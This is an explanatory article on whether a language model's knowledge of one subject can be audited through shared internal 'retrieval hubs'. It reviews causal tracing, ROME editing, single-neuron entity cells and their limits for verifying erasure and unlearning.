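# Auditing what a language model knows about a subject through shared retrieval hubs

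## What it would take to audit a model's knowledge of one subject

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. In the process it picks up facts about people, places, species and devices, and it can then answer questions about them without looking anything up. The facts are stored across billions of numerical weights rather than in separate entries. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time and leaves no record of which ones matter for which fact.

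An auditor may want to list everything a language model knows about a subject, or to verify that the knowledge is gone after someone has tried to remove it. Either can be attempted by asking the model questions, but there is no end to the questions one could ask. Researchers who study the internals of these models have found some evidence that a model sometimes uses the same few components to answer different questions about one subject. An auditor might then be able to examine those components directly instead of relying on questions alone.

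Listing what a model knows matters when someone requests erasure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, with exceptions for freedom of expression and other interests. With a search engine, the person submits web addresses and the company drops them from its index. A language model has no such index. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, but Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that they start from a ready-made list of what to forget and offer no way to draw one up. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI asks applicants for the personal details that have appeared in responses and for links to those chats, so applicants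 can only report what earlier questions happened to reveal.

Suppose a developer wants to verify that an unlearning procedure has removed instructions for making a toxin from a model before publishing its weights. The evaluator knows exactly what to look for, but it is hard to be confident that the knowledge is gone, since anyone who downloads the weights can probe or retrain the model for as long as they like. Privacy law sets a comparable standard for companies that call a model anonymous, described in an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data, directly or through queries, be "insignificant", taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

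### How a question passes through a model

A model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads the residual stream and adds to it. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model, has 28 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

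Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: in the prompt "The birthplace of Marie Curie is", it lets the vector at "is" draw on whatever has built up at "Curie". The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and contains many thousands of neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that the neuron writes back to it. In simplified form, if h is the residual stream at some position, d the detector and w the output vector, then

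a = f(d · h), and h becomes h + a·w,

where the function f turns the strength of the match into the neuron's activation, a. Only a varies from prompt to prompt; w is fixed. This matters for auditing. A neuron that fires on the name "Marie Curie" adds the same vector whether the question concerns her birthplace or her husband, so the choice between those facts has to happen somewhere else in the network.

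Three tools recur in the experiments. In ablation, a researcher switches off a component, or scales or reverses its activation, and observes what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. For example, a researcher could run the birthplace prompt for Marie Curie and again for Alan Turing, copy the vector at "Curie" over the one at "Turing", and see whether the answer changes from London to Warsaw. Attribution estimates how much each component contributed to an output, often by calculating how the output would respond to a tiny change in that component. It takes little enough compute to run on every neuron, but an intervention may not confirm the estimates. Ablation can also mislead, because if a second component compensates for the one switched off, the answer stays the same and the first component looks unimportant even though the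 model normally relies on it.

### What an audit needs from a hub

A "retrieval hub" is an internal component or state that many different questions about one entity pass through. An entity is any named thing a model can hold facts about. Most studies use other names for hubs. A hub might be a single neuron, like the "entity cells" that Yona and colleagues looked for, or a whole state, such as the residual stream at the last token of a name. The term is unrelated to the "semantic hub" hypothesis that a model represents the same meaning in a shared way across languages.

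A hub can support an audit only if questions about the subject converge on it, whatever attribute they concern and however they are worded. An auditor can't assume this even for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring where models hold facts, used causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores internal states one at a time. With one wording, the tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris at layer 16, and with two others it gave layers 12 and 20. For the Space Needle's location in Seattle, the result shifted from layer 18 to 14. These few examples show only the layer where the measurement peaked, so they don't rule out a shared component, but a hub found with one wording needs to be tested on others.

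The hub must also be selective, responding to this subject and not to related ones. When Yona and colleagues mapped 200 entities to their most consistent neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Japan and the Empire of Japan shared a neuron, as did Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The hub's contents must also be readable, meaning that the auditor can translate them into statements about the subject. Finally, no knowledge about the subject may bypass the hub. This is a much stronger form of convergence, because an auditor can check convergence on a sample of questions, but a claim that nothing bypasses the hub covers every question, including those nobody has thought of.

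Suppose a model has learned four facts about a fictional engineer, Ilse Marwick: she comes from Leith, she designed the Torrin valve, she is married to a pianist, and a court fined her in 2011. An auditor finds a neuron that fires on her name, then tries to list what the model has learned about her.

If questions about the fine activate a different neuron, perhaps because their wording resembles court reports, the list will omit the fine. If the neuron also fires for her brother Callum, the auditor may list his birthplace as hers. The neuron's output vector may only identify her, with later layers using it to look up the rest, in which case the auditor recovers her name but no facts. The question "Who designed the Torrin valve?" does not contain her name, so the model may answer it correctly without the neuron firing, and the list would then miss whatever the model associates with her through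 the valve. A list with these faults could still be useful to her, but the auditor could not claim that it is complete.

Now suppose that the developer has tried to make the model forget Marwick. To show that some knowledge remains, the auditor needs only one question that gets the model to recall the fine, whether or not the model has a hub. The auditor also needs a control, because a right answer can come from guesswork or from hints in the prompt. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested GPT-4o on 50 attributes of ordinary EU residents and found 11 that it generated with at least 60% accuracy, among them gender, hair color and languages spoken. A first name and a surname can be enough to guess some of these. To address this, Staufer and Morehouse checked their scoring method by comparing famous people with invented ones, and they report that accuracy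 held up for less common traits such as blue eyes.

Showing that nothing remains is harder for a reason that Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make explicit in their definitions. They gave models the original source text, cut off just before the answer, and sampled eight completions. They also ran a variant that ended in a direct question. Writing g(q) for the share of gradable answers to prompt q that were correct, they say that a model encodes a fact if

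g(q) > 0.5 for at least one such prompt q.

One correct answer to a favorable prompt is enough to show that a model encodes a fact, but no finite number of failures can prove that it doesn't, because an untried prompt might succeed. Calderon and colleagues ran into this problem. Some facts failed both of their encoding tests, yet the models answered questions about them correctly after working through intermediate steps. They think the models may have inferred these answers from other facts, but they acknowledge that the tests may have missed facts the models did encode.

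Staufer tested whether models ranked the true value of an attribute above 100 false ones, across 11 wordings. For well-known people, LLaMA 3.1-8B scored 38.8% on a strict measure that rewards consistency across wordings. When Staufer counted a fact as memorized if at least one wording succeeded, the rate rose above 80% for every attribute tested. He suggests that the lenient count may be the legally relevant one, because data that a foreseeable question can retrieve is accessible. The EDPB's test also supports the lenient count, but it covers only means reasonably likely to be used, so a company need not rule out every conceivable prompt.

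Using a hub shifts the burden of proof from questions to routes through the network. Instead of trying every prompt about Marwick, the auditor looks at one neuron and finds it silent. But the valve question still works, and the silence would prove something only if nothing bypassed the neuron, which is itself a claim about every case. The shift could still be worthwhile, because a network has a fixed number of components and a researcher can intervene on them.

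### Storage and access

Even if nothing bypasses a hub, the facts may be stored elsewhere in the network. Yona and colleagues interpret their neurons as access points that "gate access to distributed factual circuits". If that is right, disabling Marwick's neuron blocks the usual route to the facts about her but leaves them in the weights of later layers. Any other input that puts a similar vector into the residual stream could bring them back, and so could a little retraining that rebuilds the route.

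Large commercial models also seem to store facts that they cannot always recall. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were frontier models at the time, encoded 95–98% of them. Yet frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the strict test for recall, which required a model to pass four questions about each fact, including two that ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. But reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly, which would be hard to explain if the facts were missing. Models were also worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but recognized the right answers equally well when both kinds were multiple-choice.

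Frontier models encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. This is the most awkward result for erasure, because private individuals, who according to Staufer account for 84% of requests to Google to remove search results, are mostly more obscure than anything on Wikipedia. If the pattern extends to them, a person who asks a chatbot about herself and gets nothing back has learned little about what the model encodes.

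Whether information is "gone" therefore depends on who has access to the model. OpenAI says that after a successful request, the information no longer appears in ChatGPT's responses. An output filter could achieve that without changing the weights. This may be enough for someone worried about what strangers see when they type in her name, but not for the developer with the toxin instructions, who is about to release the weights publicly.

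### Three meanings of "localized"

Researchers often describe knowledge as "localized" in some part of a model, but the word covers three different claims. Knowledge is representationally localized if a researcher can read it from a small set of internal units. It is causally localized if intervening on a small set of units changes how the model expresses it. It is locally editable if changing a small region of the weights alters it without disturbing other knowledge. In an audit, readability concerns representational localization, convergence and bypass concern causal localization, and removing a fact from the weights concerns local editability.

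Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A researcher may be able to decode Marwick's birthplace from a vector that the model never uses when answering, and the same information may also exist elsewhere. Conversely, a component can be necessary for the answer without containing the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, adds that a component with a large effect on the output may account for only a fraction of the mechanism behind it. A successful edit may also leave the original fact in place, because new weights in a late layer can override it before it reaches the output.

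The most direct comparison is between causal evidence and editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers that causal tracing picked out, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well across many layers where the tracing scores had dropped. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this, since ablation and attribution closely agreed with tracing in both models. The researchers chose where to edit by testing edits at different layers and token positions.

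## Causal tracing: how facts were first located, and why editing disagreed

Most attempts to locate a fact inside a language model build on or dispute an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact, working mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times.

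### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers record the state at every token after every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer, so the model loses track of what the sentence is about and "Seattle" becomes less likely. They then repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the state from the clean run and let the rest of the computation continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that one state carried enough information to repair the answer. Its indirect effect is

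IE = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Meng and colleagues did this for every token and layer, over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The new finding was the large effect at the earlier site, about a third of the way through the network and several tokens before the answer.

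To separate the roles of the MLPs and attention, the researchers restored only one or the other's contribution. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. The need for ten layers shows that the decisive information built up gradually even in this founding experiment, so a hub may not be very small.

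To test the MLPs' role, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before, but froze the MLPs at that token so that they kept producing their corrupted outputs. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. This makes sense if the low-layer state mainly identifies the Space Needle, and the middle MLPs use that identity to look up what the model has learned about it. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

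The last token of a name matters most on average, but there are exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". When it recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Electric" hardly mattered. An auditor who always looks at the last token will therefore sometimes look in the wrong place.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the site, though not always the component. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same early and late sites in every language model tested. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the early MLP site in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and both diffusion models. The diffusion models are more interesting because they can use the words after a name when processing it, so they could have assembled the fact elsewhere. However, their peaks were weaker and more spread out.

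Qwen models have produced conflicting results. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the usual MLP effect, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more. Freezing attention at its corrupted values barely changed the effect, which seemed to contradict this finding, but zeroing the outputs of five layers at a time again pointed to early attention. The diffusion study also found some early attention effect in Qwen, but a stronger MLP effect, so the disagreement may be partly a matter of degree or model size. An auditor can't assume that the same layer, or even the same type of component, will matter in another model family.

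The type of input matters too. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, *Too Late to Recall* found only the late site. A hub located with text prompts might therefore not activate when a photograph introduces the subject.

### From finding a fact to rewriting it

Meng and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing the weights. If a middle MLP layer links the Space Needle to Seattle, a small change to that layer should be able to link it to Paris instead. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's output matrix W as a lookup table. The address k is the pattern of activation across the layer's neurons at the last token of the name, averaged over several lead-in texts. The entry is what the layer writes to the residual stream in response, Wk. ROME searches for a new entry v that makes the model answer "Paris", then replaces W with

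W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C summarizes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject, with a different activation pattern, the output changes only to the extent that its pattern overlaps with k under this weighting, so most other facts should survive.

The address identifies the subject, and the entry appears to hold several of the subject's properties. ROME therefore includes a penalty that keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that changing the city does not also change what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

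After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in middle layers, so the tracing and editing results seemed to support each other.

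A ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city does not change the model's answer when the prompt asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit. An edit at Ilse Marwick's name might likewise leave the model's answer to "Who designed the Torrin valve?" unchanged.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether different facts about one subject share a hub, meaning that they pass through the same components. Most subjects appear only once in CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for the experiments, which has 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects. The experiments instead showed that facts about different subjects tend to pass through the same kind of place.

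### Many facts at the end of a name

The best early evidence that they might came a year later. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed information from the name to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

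Their account has three steps. Early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the state at the last token of its name. Information from the words that express the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the final token of the prompt. Finally, attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the state at the name's last token.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens to test the order in which information reaches the final token. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject's name across a group of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the final token before the information about the subject does.

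To examine the enriched state, they converted it into scores over the model's vocabulary, as a model normally does with its final state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers, the share was close to 50%. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the tokens included "football", "NFL" and "retired". The average of the name's input vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so very little of this information was there at the start. Switching off a block of early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

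Attention did most of the extraction. At the final token, the attention output's top-scoring token was the eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

The model's structure also gives a reason to look for a hub at the name. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the state at "Music" can't depend on anything after it. "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in" produce identical states at that token in every layer. If the model retrieves facts there, it must do so before processing the question, and the simplest way to cover any question that might follow is to retrieve many facts at once. Identical states don't prove that this happens, since the state might contain little more than the subject's identity, but the Wikipedia test suggests that it contains much more. In "Who owns Beats Music?" the question comes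 before the name, so the state at the name could vary with the question.

An auditor could in principle read this state and list its contents, but the same experiments show two difficulties. First, a token can appear in a Wikipedia passage about someone without being true of them. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". More seriously, when attention extracted the right answer, that answer's average rank in the subject's state was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. A few very low-ranked answers could account for much of that average, but a list of the top 50 tokens would probably miss many facts the model can use.

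Some of the missing information may be stored in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer. The enriched state may then serve partly to look up a fact stored in the head.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that recall combines several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favor the right answer. If so, ablating any one of them may leave the answer unchanged.

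### Michael Jordan's neurons

If many facts come together at the end of a name, perhaps a few neurons put them there. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out the lookup neuron by neuron. They limited the task to recalling whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could do this well for many athletes.

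The results broadly matched the account by Geva and colleagues. By layer 6, a simple linear readout could identify the sport from the last token of the name with about 90% accuracy, and one attention head in layer 16 was responsible for much of its transfer to the answer. When the Google DeepMind researchers gave the model only a name, with no mention of sport, the readout was only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that the model looks up at least some facts automatically whenever a name appears.

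Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player, so the early MLPs have to combine the two. Nanda and colleagues' simplest hypothesis, which they called single-step detokenization, is that certain neurons respond to "Michael Jordan" but not to either name alone, and write all the model's facts about him into the residual stream. That would be close to ideal for an auditor, and it predicts that the same neurons should matter for every fact about him.

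They tested this on nine facts about Jordan, including his college's state, his shirt number, the team he owned and the film *Space Jam*. They ablated the neurons in five MLP layers one at a time, setting each to its average value across all the athletes, and measured how the log probability of each right answer changed. If the facts shared neurons, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, possibly just because both answers are years.

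Other results counted against the hypothesis. It implied that the five layers work in parallel, but accuracy fell when Google DeepMind cut the connections between them. Many of the neurons with the most direct influence on the answer also built on combinations that earlier layers had already computed.

The team's other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", did not require shared neurons. Early layers would turn each full name into a unique code, and later neurons would respond to groups of codes. One neuron could fire for every basketball player and another for everyone on a Chicago team, so Jordan's facts would have no neuron in common. The strict version failed too. It implied that nobody could read the sport from the state until the lookup began, but the readout improved gradually across layers. It also implied that early layers treat famous and unknown names alike, but known names produced larger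 MLP outputs. A looser version may still be right, though the researchers admit it is very hard to refute.

One neuron was easy to interpret, but it was tied to an attribute, not a person. It fired more on baseball players than on other athletes, and ablating it made the model clearly worse at predicting their sport. On Wikipedia text it also fired on apparently unrelated words, such as "External" in "External Links".

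The Jordan test covers one man and one small model, and ablating neurons one at a time can miss effects when other neurons compensate. It still shows that we can't infer shared neurons from a shared state. All of Jordan's facts may be available in one state at the end of his name even if different neurons put them there. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues later reported in Qwen2.5-7B are closer to what the DeepMind team hoped to find.

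### Editing where the fact isn't

Meng and colleagues had averaged tracing and editing results over many facts before comparing them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing often placed these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

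For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a series of layers and edited the fact with ROME at the same layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should score higher where the fact's tracing effect is larger. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

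Those percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they appear, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for edit scores on paraphrases and neighboring subjects, with another dataset, and with GPT-2 XL. The uniformly high scores also weaken the original argument, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success at the traced site is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

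Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that seemed more likely to depend on where a fact is stored. One of these, erasure, is the closest to unlearning because it lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a false one. They used four editing methods, and tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance across all combinations of task and method.

They propose that an edit may override a stored fact without changing it. A strong new signal from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Someone who checks only the model's answers can't tell whether an edit replaced "Seattle" with "Paris" or left "Seattle" stored and overrode it.

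Much of the tracing evidence still holds despite this. Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where information about a fact travels, which is a separate question from where best to change it. They also say tracing identifies the right token, since ROME works better at the last token of the name than elsewhere. In the later work on diffusion models, edits were also most successful at that token, and much less successful just after the name.

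Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit is evidence of location at all. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 randomly chosen heads and usually found little effect, which at first suggested that the selected heads were special.

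The comparison wasn't fair, however, because the method derived its vectors from the same activity it had used to choose the heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Training at the selected heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, but training at random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were also as effective, although none had stood out in the original search.

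Truthfulness is a general tendency, and it may be easier to change by editing many different places than a single fact about the Space Needle would be. Wang and Veitch also changed attention heads, while ROME changes an MLP. Facts could therefore still have specific locations, but the experiment shows that a researcher who edits a suspected hub and gets the expected change also needs to try equally good edits elsewhere.

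### Using tracing in an audit

Causal tracing would narrow the search for an auditor investigating what a model knows about Ilse Marwick. It would probably point to the last token of her name and a range of layers, which the auditor could then examine by other means. But it can't produce a list of facts, because the indirect effect measures how far a particular answer recovers. To trace the 2011 fine, the auditor has to know about it already.

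Tracing her name also cannot rule out other routes to her, such as the question about the Torrin valve. That prompt does not contain "Marwick", so the auditor would have to add noise to the valve's name instead, and then do the same for every other object, place and relative that might lead back to her.

Tracing is least useful after an attempt at deletion. Suppose the developer has trained the model to stop mentioning the fine. The right answer is now improbable even in the clean run, so corrupting the name barely lowers its probability and leaves almost nothing to restore. The trace will be flat whether the training removed the fact from the weights or only stopped the model from recalling it. If the developer used an edit like ROME instead, the model may assign high probability to a false answer while the layers that supplied the true one remain unchanged.

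## Entity cells: single neurons tied to one named entity

Causal tracing can narrow an auditor's search to the last token of a name and a range of layers, but each layer contains thousands of neurons. In April 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that for many famous subjects, a single neuron has a large effect on what the model recalls. They call this neuron an entity cell. It is an MLP neuron that responds strongly and consistently to one entity across varied prompts, and its output vector moves the model toward that entity. Their experiments are the most direct evidence yet for a retrieval hub small enough to examine on its own.

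The strongest results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't been trained to act as a chat assistant. The researchers tested 200 popular entities from PopQA, a question set that draws on Wikidata. They began with countries, cities and widely known people, then added the most popular remaining subjects that had at least two questions each. The list includes Barack Obama, Paris, the European Union, Thor, and films such as *Up* and *Saw*.

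### Scoring half a million neurons

To find an entity's cell, the researchers gave the model short phrases such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. The attribute has to come before the name because later words can't affect the activations there. If it came after, every neuron would look perfectly consistent across the phrases.

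Some neurons are nearly always active and others hardly ever, so raw activations are hard to compare. The researchers therefore ran 399 generic prompts and calculated each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ. They then rescaled each activation a as

z = (a − μ) / σ,

which gives the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the neuron's usual level. Across all the phrases about one entity, a neuron's stability score is

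S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

The neuron with the highest score anywhere in the network becomes the candidate cell. (Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose an auditor tries three phrases about Ilse Marwick and compares two neurons. Neuron A's activation usually has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its activations for the three phrases are 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1, which give z values of 8, 9 and 10. These have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so S = 9²/0.82, or about 99. Neuron B has z values of 2, 12 and 22. Their mean is higher, at 12, but their standard deviation is about 8.2, so S = 12²/8.2, or about 18. Neuron A scores higher because it responds to Marwick whichever attribute the phrase mentions, while neuron B might respond to legal matters and fire mainly on "The legal status of Ilse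 Marwick".

The score does not compare one entity with another, so it cannot show that a neuron is selective for one entity. A neuron that fires equally for every politician could score as well for Obama as one that fires only for him. Normalization doesn't prevent this, because the generic prompts are unfinished statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which ends on an ordinary word rather than a name.

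The score is also unreliable when there are few prompts. Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes for their phrases but report only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. With two prompts, the standard deviation can be close to zero by chance. A neuron with z values of 1.00 and 1.01 barely responds to the name, yet it would score about 202, twice as much as neuron A. Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million MLP neurons, so some such coincidences are likely, and a high score alone is weak evidence that a neuron is related to the entity.

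### Early layers and other spellings

For 198 of the 200 entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28 layers. The exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", whose top neurons were in layers 22 and 27. Both are also ordinary words, so the model may need more context to recognize them as names.

An early location makes sense if the model has to work out who a name refers to before it can add the subject's attributes to the residual stream, which Geva and colleagues found happens in the early layers of GPT-style models. But the score S may also favor early layers. The words before the name have had little chance to influence its state there, so activations should vary less from phrase to phrase, which raises the score. Yona and colleagues point out that neurons from every layer compete in the ranking. In the four models they tested from other families, the top neurons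 were generally deeper and more spread out, so the score doesn't guarantee that early neurons rank highest, though it may exaggerate the pattern.

The researchers then repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, number 10941 in layer 2. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The search would be unlikely to keep selecting the same neuron by coincidence, so it seems to have found a real link between neuron and entity, at least for these three entities.

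This would help an auditor, because documents often misspell people's names. However, the researchers tested only names, not descriptions such as "the 44th president". An auditor would also want to know what happens when a question gives a fact and asks for the name, as in "Who designed the Torrin valve?"

A model can also recognize an entity under different names without relying on one neuron. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues grouped the internal states of five models by similarity and checked whether mentions of the same entity ended up together and mentions of different entities stayed apart. They found that the models identify entities effectively. Because this test used whole internal states rather than single neurons, an auditor who finds no cell for Marwick can't conclude that the model fails to recognize her.

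### Reversing a cell

To test whether the cells affect recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied each cell's activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored recall on a scale based on the log probability of the right answers, where 1 means normal recall. The reference point for lost recall is the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one.

The score for Obama fell to 0.123 with α at −3, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. The model still continued the prompt fluently but had lost much of its ability to recall facts about Obama. Across all 200 entities, the researchers call 131 cells trustworthy because they passed a similar test, which required a substantial loss for the target entity without destabilizing the model.

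They interpret the result as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, but a negative α does more than remove a neuron. The cell normally adds a·w to the residual stream, and removing it (α = 0) means it adds nothing. At α = −3 it adds −3a·w, which moves the residual stream four times as far from its normal state as removal would. If other neurons also help identify Obama, the reversed cell could cancel their contributions, and recall would fail even though it could have succeeded without the cell.

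When one neuron is removed, others can do its job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. One group of six neurons makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then removed members of the group by setting their activations to zero. They measured the effect as KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities stay the same. It was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with none. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though one of the six could produce most of the group's effect by itself.

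Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. If several neurons push the output toward Obama in the same way, removing his cell would change little, and only reversing it would outweigh the others. But removing one neuron from another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so a single neuron can also be critical. A researcher would need to compare the results at α = 0 to find out which pattern applies to an entity cell.

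Yona and colleagues changed only activations, so the model's weights stayed the same, and setting α back to 1 would restore normal recall. An evaluator auditing for deletion who only questioned the suppressed model about Obama might wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been removed.

### Replacing a name with a neuron

Suppression shows that a cell can block recall. Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a cell could make up for a missing name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", they replaced the name with the letter X. At the X, they replaced the model's state with an average over many entities, which tells the model that some entity is there but not which one. They then set one neuron, Obama's cell, to

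activation = m + s(v − m),

where m is the cell's average level across entities, v is its level when Obama's name is present, and s is the strength of the injection. If the model then answers "Michelle", the cell has supplied enough information to identify him.

The researchers asked two questions about each of the 131 entities with a trustworthy cell, for a total of 262. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. With the real name in place, the model answered only 109 questions correctly, so the researchers focused on those. Injecting the right cell produced a correct answer to 63.3% of them. The rate was 1.8% both with the average state alone and with a different entity's cell injected.

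The gap is large, and the wrong-cell control shows that activating an arbitrary entity cell isn't enough. The effect also seems to come mostly from one neuron. When results are counted by entity instead of by question, 41 of 79 entities passed with a single cell, and injecting the top five neurons added only one more.

The 63.3% is probably too high, because for each entity the researchers tried nine strengths between 1 and 200 and kept the one that worked best. They acknowledge that this is optimistic. Choosing the strength on one question and testing it on another would be fairer.

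High strengths also push a neuron far outside its normal range. If a cell's average level is 0.1 and it reaches 2.1 for Obama, then s = 1 sets it to 2.1, while s = 200 sets it to about 400. Success at that level would show that the cell's output vector points toward Obama, but not that its normal activity is enough to identify him.

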